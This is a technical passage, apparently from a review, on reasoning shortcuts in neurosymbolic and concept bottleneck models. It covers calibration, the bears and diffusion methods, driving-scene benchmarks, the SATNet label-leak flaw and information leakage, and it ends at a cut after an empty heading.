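Researchers measure the problem with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

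$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. A detector that assigns 98 percent confidence to every reading but is correct on only 43 percent of them has an ECE of 0.55.

In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) measured the ECE on the earlier task with the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Those sums determine 0 and 1 but leave three possible readings of the other digits. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks all identified about 43 percent of digits correctly, with a feature ECE of about 0.70. Their label ECE was only 0.01 to 0.02, so good label calibration is no evidence that the features are well calibrated.

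Part of the cause is that training amplifies small initial preferences. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) restates a "winner-take-all" theorem by Zombori and colleagues. If two combinations both fit the label, a training step raises the probability of the more probable one relative to the other. The proof covers only single-layer networks, but the same effect appeared in experiments with deeper ones. The starting weights can therefore determine which explanation the model ends up giving with confidence.

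### The independence problem

Many models also cannot properly represent uncertainty about which combination of feature values is correct, because they give each feature its own probability and multiply these to get the probability of a combination. Suppose the label of an exclusive-or example is 1, and nothing indicates whether the bits are (1,0) or (0,1). A model should give each of these pairs a probability of one half. Each bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives one quarter to each of the four possible pairs, including (0,0) and (1,1), which the label rules out.

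| Bits | Equal doubt between the two readings | Independent bits, each 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the correct label | 1 | 0.5 |

The independent model puts 0.25 on each of (1,1) and (0,0), which both contradict the label, so its semantic loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training can reduce the loss to zero only by making the model certain of one pair, and training provides no basis for choosing the right one.

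*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this. An independent model minimises the semantic loss only if it assigns probability 1 to particular values of some features, and those values guarantee the label. For a "stop" image, it can assign probability 1 to a red light and leave the pedestrian uncertain, or the reverse. It cannot assign probability 1 to at least one of them being present while leaving both uncertain.

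Faronius and Dos Martires dispute that independence causes the bias. The 2024 paper used a traffic light whose red and green lamps may not both be on, and its loss covered only examples that obeyed this rule. When Faronius and Dos Martires also trained on violations, their independent model did not show the bias. Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this version has no shortcuts for a detector that classifies each lamp separately. Both lamps are on in a violation, so the detector learns what a lit lamp looks like and can then learn to distinguish it from an unlit one. In their own test, an independent model classified 99.9 percent of the lamps correctly.

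The two results are compatible, because assuming independence does little harm when the labels determine the features but hides the ambiguity when they do not. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) adds that independence is a modelling choice, since DeepProbLog's rules can express dependent features through shared causes. An auditor therefore has to check whether the particular model was built to assume independence, which cannot be inferred from the name of the system.

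A detector can remain poorly calibrated even without the independence assumption. Van Krieken and colleagues tested one that uses its prediction for the first bit when predicting the second. With the semantic loss, its feature ECE on exclusive-or was 0.55, the same as for the independent model. A loss that rewards equal probabilities for all consistent combinations reduced it to 0.10, but it also lowered feature accuracy on the traffic-light task from 99.9 to 88.8 percent because it spreads probability even where the labels determine the answer.

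### Bears: an ensemble that has to disagree

The method *bears* ("be aware of reasoning shortcuts") builds on the comparison of several detectors. It does not wait for different runs to find different shortcuts, but rewards them for doing so:

1. Train one detector on the labels in the usual way.
2. Train another that fits the labels but gives different features from the detectors already trained.
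3. Repeat until there are five to ten detectors.
4. Average their probabilities for whole combinations of features.

Detector number t maximises

$$\ln q_t(y\mid x)+\gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q_t(c\mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}q_j(c\mid x)\Big)+\gamma_2\,H\big(q_t(c\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new detector's probabilities are from the group's average. For two detectors, it is zero if they give the same reading and ln 2 if both are certain but give different readings. The last term rewards uncertainty. The builder sets the weights γ₁ and γ₂.

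For exclusive-or, averaging the outputs of a correct detector and one that swaps the bits gives a probability of 0.5 to (1,0), 0.5 to (0,1) and 0 to (1,1). The average can represent uncertainty between (1,0) and (0,1) even though each detector treats the bits as independent.

On the four-sum task, bears reduced the feature ECE from about 0.70 to between 0.36 and 0.38 for all three types of model. Ordinary deep ensembles, which do not use the theory to make their members differ, reduced it only to between 0.64 and 0.69. Their members probably shared much the same wrong reading, which is the weakness of comparing detectors that were not trained to differ.

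Training time grows in proportion to the number of detectors. Faster methods estimate uncertainty from a single trained detector, for example by switching off random neurons or by approximating the range of weights that fit the data. On the same task, switching off neurons left the ECE at 0.69 or 0.70, and the approximation lowered it to between 0.55 and 0.65. Both methods stay close to the weights of one trained network, but a different shortcut may require very different weights.

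### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) represents the doubt within a single model. Its detector starts with every feature hidden and reveals the features gradually, based on the image and the features already revealed. For an ambiguous exclusive-or example, it might reveal the first bit as 0 or 1 with equal probability, then reveal the second as the opposite of the first. It would then produce (1,0) and (0,1) half the time each, but never (1,1).

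Each training step works as follows:

1. The current model proposes a feature combination that fits the label.
2. The program hides a random part of that combination.
3. The network predicts the hidden features, and one loss term penalises its mistakes.
4. The theory infers a label from the predicted features, and another term penalises a wrong label.
5. A third term rewards the model for spreading its proposals over many combinations.

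To predict a label, the program draws several feature combinations from the model, applies the theory to each and takes the most common result. The table compares methods over ten runs, with accuracies in percent. The two diffusion models differ in the third loss term, which spreads probability over every combination in the "all" version and only over those that fit the label in the "consistent" version.

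| Model | Four sums, labels | Four sums, features | Four sums, feature ECE | Even and odd, labels | Even and odd, features | Even and odd, feature ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 0.69 | 70.8 | 0.4 | 0.81 |
| Semantic loss | 99.6 | 42.9 | 0.71 | 97.4 | 0.3 | 0.82 |
| Bears with DeepProbLog | 99.2 | 43.3 | 0.37 | 92.0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Bears with semantic loss | 99.8 | 42.9 | 0.38 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
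| Diffusion, all | 99.1 | 79.4 | 0.38 | 97.5 | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Diffusion, consistent | 99.1 | 71.2 | 0.05 | 98.3 | 20.3 | 0.03 |

Bears improves calibration without correcting the features. The "consistent" diffusion model improves both, but its higher feature accuracy does not mean that it has resolved the ambiguity, because most of the gain comes from no longer committing to a single wrong reading of the digits. In the even-and-odd task, the sums allow six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, and each digit is correct in only one of its six readings. A detector that chose among them with equal probability would score 17 percent, close to the model's 20.3 percent. On the four-sum task, which has three readings, the same strategy would score about 62 percent.

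For an auditor, the low ECE is more useful than the feature accuracy. If the model gives a digit a probability of 0.2, its explanation is probably wrong, but the reader can see that from the probability. The auditor still needs the annotated sample to confirm that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because computing ECE requires true feature labels.

The diffusion model's performance depended critically on the weights of its loss terms. The model also needs either a theory that software can compile into an efficient form or a label that divides into separate parts, such as the digits of a sum.

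### Reuse the detector on a new task

The last check applies the detector to a different rule or to combinations of features that did not occur in training. It needs new labels, but these are often easier to get than feature labels. Under any correct theory, an input whose features are all detected correctly also gets the correct label. Accuracy on the new labels is therefore an upper limit on the share of new inputs for which the detector gets every feature right.

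The auditor should choose cases in which errors cannot cancel. For example, a detector that misreads every digit by five reads 0 + 9 as 5 + 4 and still gets the right sum, but it reads 0 + 1 as 5 + 6 and gets the wrong one.

Marconato and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their 2023 study of *continual learning*, in which a model trains on several tasks in sequence. In one experiment, DeepProbLog first learned four sums of even digits, then all sums of odd digits. The final test used unseen pairs, such as an even digit with an odd one. In a second experiment, the model judged whether two rendered objects had the same colour or the same shape. Each of its five tasks introduced two new colours and two new shapes, and the final test combined objects from different tasks.

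Models often forget earlier tasks, so the study compared ways to prevent this. DER++ replays stored examples with their labels and the model's earlier label predictions. The study's own method, COOL, also replays the detector's earlier feature probabilities and penalises changes to them. Both methods received the same share of feature labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Feature labels | Method | Digits, labels | Digits, features | Digits, unseen pairs | Objects, labels | Objects, features | Objects, unseen pairs |
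|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DER++ | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| None | COOL | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| 1% | DER++ | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| 10% | DER++ | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
| 10% | COOL | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

With 10 percent of the feature labels, DER++ beat COOL by 11 points on the digit tasks both had trained on, but lost by 52 points on unseen pairs. Someone who compared label accuracy only on the familiar tasks would have chosen the worse digit detector. DER++ read about half of the digits correctly, as it would if it read the odd digits correctly and the even ones wrongly. It would then get most sums of an odd and an even digit wrong, which fits its 5 percent accuracy on the unseen pairs.

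Without feature labels, a detector can reuse the same two colour names and the same two shape names in every task, which would explain the object results. For two objects from different tasks, the colour names would then differ half the time, as would the shape names, so both would differ in a quarter of cases. This is close to the measured scores of 23 and 26 percent. However, the test is flawed because its correct answer is always "different colour and different shape", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100 percent. COOL's high score counts as evidence only because its feature accuracy is also high.

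COOL needed feature labels for only one percent of examples, about 30 per digit task and 12 per object task. It needed none when the training sums allowed no shortcuts. In a sequence of nine addition tasks that together covered every sum from 0 to 17, it reached 84.5 percent feature accuracy from the sum labels alone, compared with 77.1 percent for DER++.

Later researchers routinely test models on unseen combinations, and models trained without feature labels still do badly on them. In van Krieken and colleagues' comparison, DeepProbLog's label accuracy on the four-sum task fell from 98.2 percent on familiar sums to 5.8 percent on new ones. The "consistent" diffusion model did best, at 28.3 percent. On the even-and-odd task, no method exceeded 7.3 percent. *LTLZinc* (2025), a framework for generating continual and time-dependent tasks, reports that a simple change in how training examples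 are sampled can make shortcuts much more likely, even when the rule stays the same.

A model can score poorly on a new task even if its original explanations were right, because its detector may label familiar images correctly but fail on new combinations of objects. Annotating a small sample of both old and new inputs can show whether this happened. If fidelity is high on the old inputs and low on the new ones, the detector needs more varied training images. If fidelity is low on both, the explanations were already wrong on the original task.

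## Results on driving scenes and other complex images

Most of the experiments described so far used handwritten digits or simple shapes. Traffic scenes contain features that are harder to recognise, and the annotations used as ground truth contain mistakes. A detector can therefore score badly on such images without having learned a shortcut.

### The driving and object tasks

*BDD-OIA* consists of dashcam frames chosen from a large video collection because they show complicated scenes with several possible actions. It has 16,082 training, 2,270 validation and 4,572 test images. Annotators labeled each frame with 21 yes-or-no features and four actions, and the theory connects them as follows.

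| Action | Any of these is a reason for it | Any of these rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Green light, traffic to follow, clear road | A reason to stop |
| Stop | Red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle | None |
| Turn left | Left lane, green light for the left, traffic to follow on the left | No left lane, obstacle on the left, solid line on the left |
| Turn right | The same three on the right | The same three on the right |

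Reasons in the same cell are largely interchangeable. If a green light is the only reason to drive on, a detector can report a clear road instead without changing the action. The countrss program does not support BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues had already worked out a count in 2023. They found 280 feature combinations that lead to "stop", seven that lead to "forward" and one that leads to neither. For each turn, seven combinations permit it and 57 do not. If all these combinations occur in training, a flexible detector has

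$$280^{280}\times 57^{57}\times 57^{57}\times 7^{7}\times 7^{7}\times 7^{7}\approx 10^{903}$$

label-preserving remappings.

Bortolotti and colleagues created *SDD-OIA*, which keeps the features, actions and rules but replaces the photographs with rendered 3D scenes. Their program first picks the actions, then picks a combination of features that leads to them, and finally places the objects in view of the car's camera. The feature labels are therefore exact. Experimenters can also change the rules, for example to the ambulance rules described earlier.

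The benchmark also includes the Kandinsky task, with flat coloured shapes, and *CLE4EVR*, with rendered 3D objects of up to ten colours and ten shapes. In CLE4EVR, the label is positive if at least two objects share both colour and shape. Because this rule only compares objects, a detector that swaps red and blue throughout still gets every label right. With ten colours and ten shapes, there are about 1.3 × 10¹³ such renamings. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore cannot be right that, if training covers all colours and shapes, the only remaining shortcuts attribute one object's properties to another.

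### Driving photographs

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog because it was the only one of their three models that guarantees compliance with the rules. An object-detection network fine-tuned on driving images turned each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network predicted the features from these numbers. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over ten runs and over either the four actions or the 21 features.

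| Training | Label F1 | Feature F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and feature labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, feature labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Feature labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

CBM-AUC is a comparison model by Sawada and Nakamura. It learns the annotated features together with some unnamed ones and predicts the actions with a learned linear layer instead of written rules.

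Label accuracy and feature accuracy diverge here too. The detector trained only on action labels scored 21 points lower on features than the one trained only on feature labels, but almost 7 points higher on actions. Random recognition errors would normally lower both scores. The confusion matrices for the training set show how the action-trained detector did this. For some actions, it output the same combination of features for every scene, whatever the real reason for the action.

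However, part of the difference in label F1 may come from the annotations. In many images labelled "turn left", annotators had marked the features that permit a left turn as absent. A detector that learns those feature labels faithfully will get the action wrong. Marconato and colleagues blame these annotations for the one case in which feature labels did not prevent collapse, where every version of DeepProbLog predicted that the features for a left turn were absent.

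The entropy term raised feature F1 by 9 points without any feature labels and slightly improved label F1. This result was better than the one for DeepProbLog on the even-and-odd digits, but feature F1 was still 12 points below the same network's score with feature labels.

### The benchmark comparison

Bortolotti and colleagues compared five kinds of model on the Kandinsky task and SDD-OIA. They did not report results for CLE4EVR or BDD-OIA. The scores for labels and features are F1, averaged over ten runs, and the last column gives label F1 under the ambulance rules.

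| Model | Kandinsky, labels | Kandinsky, features | Kandinsky, collapse | SDD-OIA, labels | SDD-OIA, features | SDD-OIA, collapse | SDD-OIA, ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
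| Plain neural network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks use the written theory. The concept bottleneck model instead learns a linear layer from features to labels. It was also given feature labels for 20 examples on the Kandinsky task and about 700 on SDD-OIA, covering nine safety-critical features. It had the best feature scores and the worst label scores on familiar data. Bortolotti and colleagues think a linear layer is too simple for these rules.

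The plain network and CLIP, a pre-trained image model, do not output features, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find each feature in the networks' internal values. They warn that this method can miss features that a network has learned, which makes the feature and collapse scores for those two models less reliable.

The Kandinsky result is the clearest sign of shortcuts on images other than digits. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.87 but a feature F1 of 0.25, although software had already isolated each object. Andolfi and Giunchiglia needed only nine labelled objects to reach a feature F1 above 0.9, so the shapes and colours are easy to recognise and poor recognition cannot explain the low score. The rule can explain it, because its shapes and colours are interchangeable.

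The SDD-OIA feature scores look better but are hardly above those of a constant answer. In one of Bortolotti and colleagues' tests on this dataset, a set of feature classifiers gave nearly the same combination for every image, with a collapse of 0.99, yet had a feature accuracy of 74 percent and an F1 of 0.42. A nearly constant answer would get about this F1 if the score averages the F1 for a feature's presence and the F1 for its absence. When a feature has its more common value in 74 percent of images, always reporting that value gives an F1 of 0.85 for that value and 0 for the other, or 0.43 on average. DeepProbLog's F1 of 0.49 and Logic Tensor Networks' 0.46 are only slightly higher.

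Under the ambulance rules, label F1 fell by 18 points for DeepProbLog and 10 for Logic Tensor Networks. Bad features probably caused these drops, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of feature quality, since Logic Tensor Networks had the lower feature score and lost less. The other three models have no written theory to replace, so their scores under the new rules measure something different. The plain network and CLIP did about equally well on familiar scenes and neither can be given a new rule, so the large difference between them on the ambulance test must have another cause, such as how well they generalize to new images.

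### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have improved feature prediction on BDD-OIA only a little. Van Krieken and colleagues measured a feature F1 of 10.4 percent for DeepProbLog, 18.5 percent for their diffusion model and 19.3 percent for bears. The feature calibration error was 0.39 for DeepProbLog, 0.19 for the diffusion model and 0.16 for bears. Both newer methods had a label F1 two to three points below DeepProbLog's 63.7 percent. Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes scored about as low on features.

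DeepProbLog's F1 score of 10.4 percent is far below the 39.4 percent that Marconato and colleagues reported for the same dataset, BDD-OIA. The studies may have averaged F1 differently, and including absences raises the score of rare features. The rarest features have only about 150 positive annotations, while the most common has 7,805. Scores on this dataset are therefore comparable only within a study.

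Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, trained a vision-language model directly on feature labels and then applied the written rules to its output. Training did not use the actions, so it did not reward the model for confusing features that lead to the same action. On SDD-OIA, feature accuracy rose from 0 to 37.3 percent. On scenes with combinations of actions held out of training, it reached 31.9 percent.

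These percentages appear to count an image as correct only when all 21 features are right, because Chen and colleagues treat feature accuracy as a lower bound on label accuracy, which is valid only under that definition. If errors on different features are independent, getting 37.3 percent of images fully correct corresponds to about 95 percent accuracy per feature. A model with feature labels can therefore recognise most of what SDD-OIA shows, but it would describe only about one scene in three without any errors.

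On a simpler Kandinsky task, the same approach reached 100 percent label accuracy on familiar data, 98.1 percent with new colours and 80.6 percent with new shapes. A vision-language model that Chen and colleagues trained to answer directly, without separate features or written rules, fell from almost 100 percent on familiar data to 79.8 percent with new colours and 72.9 percent with new shapes.

### Separating shortcuts from poor recognition

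A builder with feature labels can train the same detector on them, using the same images and network, and treat its score as a practical upper limit. On BDD-OIA, the detector trained on action labels fell 61 points short of a perfect feature F1. Training on feature labels alone recovered 21 of those points. Shortcuts cannot be the main explanation for the other 40, which must come from some mixture of features that are hard to recognize, bad annotations and the limits of the network.

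The 21 points reflect more than shortcuts, because feature labels also make training easier by giving the network more information per image. A test label F1 of 71 percent also does not show whether DeepProbLog fitted its training labels, as a true shortcut would. The builder should therefore also check label accuracy on the training set. If the detector fits those labels almost perfectly and still misidentifies the features on the same images, a shortcut is the likely cause. If it does not fit them, the builder should first improve the network or its training.

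Another test relies on shortcuts leaving the labels correct, which ordinary errors usually don't do. Chen and colleagues took the true features of their test images, flipped some at random and applied the rules. Label accuracy fell as the errors increased on all four datasets they tried, including SDD-OIA. A builder can adapt this test by flipping each feature as often as the trained detector gets it wrong. If the rules produce much more accurate labels from the detector's features than from the randomly flipped ones, the detector's errors tend to be ones that leave the label correct.

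On a test set for the two-feature driving rule where all four feature combinations are equally common, a detector that swaps red lights and pedestrians gets all of the labels right but only half of the feature values. A detector that made random errors at the same rate would get only 62.5 percent of the labels right. The builder should also compare the detector with one that gives a constant answer, because always reporting features that imply the most common label can also get more labels right than random errors would.

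Neither test checks whether the annotations are right. A detector loses points for correctly reporting a pedestrian whom BDD-OIA's annotators left out. If several people marked every visible feature on a few hundred test images without seeing the action labels, the results would show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from the annotations. SDD-OIA avoids this problem because its labels are exact, but a model that recognizes rendered cars and pedestrians well may not recognize real ones as well.

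### Applications outside the benchmarks

Few applied studies appear to report feature accuracy alongside label accuracy. One obstacle is a lack of suitable data. Bortolotti and colleagues note that datasets with known shortcuts are scarce, and that well-known datasets with annotated features, such as the bird photographs in CUB200, lack rules to reason with.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) describes a driving model trained on 77,558 examples from 520 simulated scenarios to give rule-based reasons for its plans. Its main measures are errors in the planned path and heading, such as the distance from the target position after three seconds. These measures do not test the stated reasons. The training data include a record of the simulated planner's decisions, so the researchers could score the reasons against that record without paying annotators.

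## When the rules are learned or written by a language model

The results so far assume a correct, hand-written theory, so only the detector can be wrong. Some models also learn their rules from data, and others get them from a language model. Errors in the features and errors in the rules can then cancel out.

### Learning features and rules together

A *concept bottleneck model* consists of a feature detector and an *inference layer*, which computes the label from the features. The layer is simple enough for people to read and is often a weighted sum. Training adjusts both parts together. Some builders supply labels for the features, while others avoid that expense and train on the final labels alone.

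In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that learns whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. In its training pairs, an even digit never comes before an odd one. The model can fit every training pair with a detector that outputs 1 for odd digits and 0 for even digits, and a rule that subtracts the second output from the first.

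| Pair | In training? | Correct label (1 = odd) | Detector's output | Learned rule | Correct rule on the same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | yes | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 7 | yes | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 2 | yes | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 7 | no | 1 | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

This is a *joint reasoning shortcut*, a wrong combination of learned features and learned rules that still produces the right labels. With the correct rule, the same detector would have only an ordinary shortcut and would still label the new pair correctly.

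Learned features have no names until someone matches them to known ones, so renaming them consistently does no harm. If a detector's first output responds to pedestrians and its second to red lights, a user can name them accordingly. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say a model has the *intended semantics* if each output corresponds one-to-one to a true feature and the rule is correct once the names are matched. Any other pairing of detector and rule that fits the labels perfectly is a *joint shortcut*.

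The number of joint shortcuts is

$$\sum_{r}\sum_{b}\mathbf{1}\big[b(r(c))=\beta(c)\ \text{for every }c\in S\big]-M$$

where r is a remapping, b is a candidate rule, and M is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For the odd-or-even task with a small range of digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts but about 100,000 joint ones. Both figures fit a task with the digits 0 to 3 and one shared detector, if the two features may also trade places and the 64 includes the correct reading.

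On that reading, the rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair of detected digits. A detector that outputs one value for even digits and another for odd digits uses only four entries. The other 12 can contain anything, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 rules. There are 12 such detectors, and trading places doubles the total to 98,304. Nearly nine in ten joint shortcuts therefore reduce the digits to odd and even.

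The guarantee for fixed theories also holds here. If there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that reaches the best possible label loss has the intended semantics. The proof needs the same assumptions. One of them, extremality, is more restrictive here because concept bottleneck models do not satisfy it in general, although most of the architectures in the experiments do.

### Scoring the features and the rule

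Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on labels alone, with each digit or object processed separately. They matched the detector's outputs to the true features by correlation before scoring the features. They scored the rule by giving it the true features, named according to that match, and computing the F1 of the resulting labels. The table covers DeepProbLog, which receives the correct rule, an ordinary concept bottleneck model, and Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its rule as a table.

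| Task | Model | Label F1 | Feature F1 | Rule F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.01 |
| Sum of two digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sum of two digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Odd or even sum | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given | 0.36 |
| Odd or even sum | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
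| Odd or even sum | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Rendered objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given | 0.57 |
| Rendered objects | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.69 | 0.44 | given | 0.88 |
| BDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The sum task has no joint shortcuts, and both models that learned its rule recovered it. On the odd-or-even task, Deep Symbolic Learning's scores match those of a detector that outputs only two of the ten digit values, which gives a collapse of 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. Each of the two values covers five digits but can be correct for only one, so its F1 is 1/3. The other eight values have an F1 of 0, so the average over all ten is 0.07. When the test feeds the true digits to the rule, most pairs fall on entries that training never used, so the rule does little better than guessing.

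Reconstruction, entropy maximisation and contrastive learning did not improve the concept bottleneck model's features or its rule on this task, though contrastive learning did reduce collapse. Bortolotti and colleagues mention a concurrent proof by Goyal and colleagues that a variant of the model with a sparsity penalty can recover the intended features.

### Correct features with a wrong rule

Accurate features guarantee accurate labels when a correct theory is written in advance, but a second experiment shows that this guarantee fails when the rule is learned. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck model without any pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. "Rule labels" are examples that give the inference layer the true features and the correct label. All scores are F1.

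| Feature labels | Rule labels | Familiar pairs, labels | Familiar pairs, rule | New pairs, labels | New pairs, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The training data leave out 25 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Feature labels teach the detector to read the digits, but the model still gets most of the missing pairs wrong. A rule can give either label to each missing pair, so even with a perfect detector, 2²⁵ rules (about 34 million) fit the training data equally well. A builder who checks only the features would miss this problem.

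Without feature labels, the score of 0.01 on new pairs is far worse than guessing. This is consistent with the subtraction rule, which outputs "odd" only when an odd digit comes before an even one. Rule labels alone do not help, because the detector still doesn't distinguish the digits. Using both kinds of label raises label F1 to 0.97. The rule score of 0.69 in that row is hard to explain, since a detector that classifies the digits correctly gives the rule the same features as the test does. The score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.27), so the step that matches outputs to features may have failed in some of them.

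Rule labels need no images, so a builder can write them for combinations that are missing from the data. But someone who knows the right label for every combination could write the theory directly.

### SATNet and the leaked labels

An earlier dispute was about whether a model had learned its features from labels at all. SATNet, introduced in 2019, is a network layer that learns logical rules and then searches for values that satisfy as many of them as possible. Its developers combined it with a digit classifier to solve "visual Sudoku", in which the given digits are handwritten images. After training on 9,000 puzzles, it solved 63.2 percent of the test puzzles, although nobody had programmed the rules. The SATNet paper received a Best Paper Honorable Mention at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning.

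In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) traced SATNet's success to a flaw in the training code. The loss compared the output with all 81 cells of the solved Sudoku board, including the digits already given. This is harmless when the input is symbolic, because the layer copies the given digits unchanged. When the input is images, the loss penalises the classifier for every given digit it misreads, so those cells act as labels for the digit images.

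Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and retrained the model. Its accuracy stayed at 97.6 percent on symbolic puzzles but fell to zero on visual ones. Even with the leaked labels, training had failed from eight of ten random starting points. In the two successful runs, the classifier learned the digits before the layer learned the puzzle.

The corrected model got the labels wrong too, so it had no reasoning shortcut. An auditor should check which values the loss compares before accepting a claim that a model learned its features without feature labels.

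Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system in three steps:

1. A clustering network sorts the digit images into nine groups without labels, with about 95 percent accuracy, and a digit classifier learns to reproduce the groups.
2. A new loss finds which group corresponds to which digit while SATNet begins to learn the rules. Only the cells that the puzzle left empty have labels.
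3. Training fixes that correspondence and then improves the classifier and the rules together.

The repaired model solved 64.8 percent of boards and read 98.9 percent of the given digits correctly. The original, with leaked labels, solved 66.5 percent in the same study. The repair failed when clustering accuracy was below roughly 88 percent, which happened in four of ten clustering runs. Topan and colleagues also found that the sensitivity to starting points was caused by a software bug and the way the code calculated gradients for the given cells.

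*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports a better result with a different network, which solved 93.5 percent of boards in SATNet's visual dataset. On a harder set of puzzles, the repaired SATNet solved none.

### Information leakage

A concept bottleneck model can also identify every feature correctly and still give a misleading explanation. *Leakage* occurs when a feature's output carries information about the label that the feature itself does not contain. For example, suppose the four combinations of red light and pedestrian are equally common, and the detector's red-light output takes these values:

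| Scene | Red-light output | Rounded to yes or no | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, with or without a pedestrian | 0.9 | yes | stop |
| Pedestrian only | 0.4 | no | stop |
| Neither | 0.1 | no | go |

The rounded output is always right. But an inference layer that stops the car whenever the unrounded output exceeds 0.25 also gets every label right from that output alone. The model would seem to base its decision on red lights while using hidden information about pedestrians.

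*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage by comparing two amounts of mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(\hat c_i;Y)-I(c_i;Y)>0$$

Here ĉ_i is the detector's output for feature i, c_i is the feature's true value, and Y is the label. In the example, the true value of the red-light feature carries 0.31 bits of information about the label and the detector's output carries 0.81, so 0.50 bits leak.

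A shortcut can have no leakage. If a detector swaps red lights and pedestrians and reports both with full confidence, each output carries the same 0.31 bits as the feature it should represent, so this measure would not detect the swap. Feature F1 would detect it but would miss the leak in the example, which this measure does detect, so an evaluator needs both.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) averages the difference over all features. In one training run per model, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic version scored 0.108. A variant called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its features. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that the stated features produced the label.

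*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) offers another test, which retrains the model after shuffling the feature labels among the training images so that they carry no information about the image or its label. If the retrained model still predicts the label well, it must be passing information through its outputs that the feature labels do not contain. A model called LF-CBM leaked strongly in the study's tests because its inference layer reads continuous values.

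*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding the outputs to yes or no before they reach the inference layer. This would remove the leak in the example, but it would not correct the swap, because the swapped outputs are already a definite yes or no.

### Symbols from trained and prompted models

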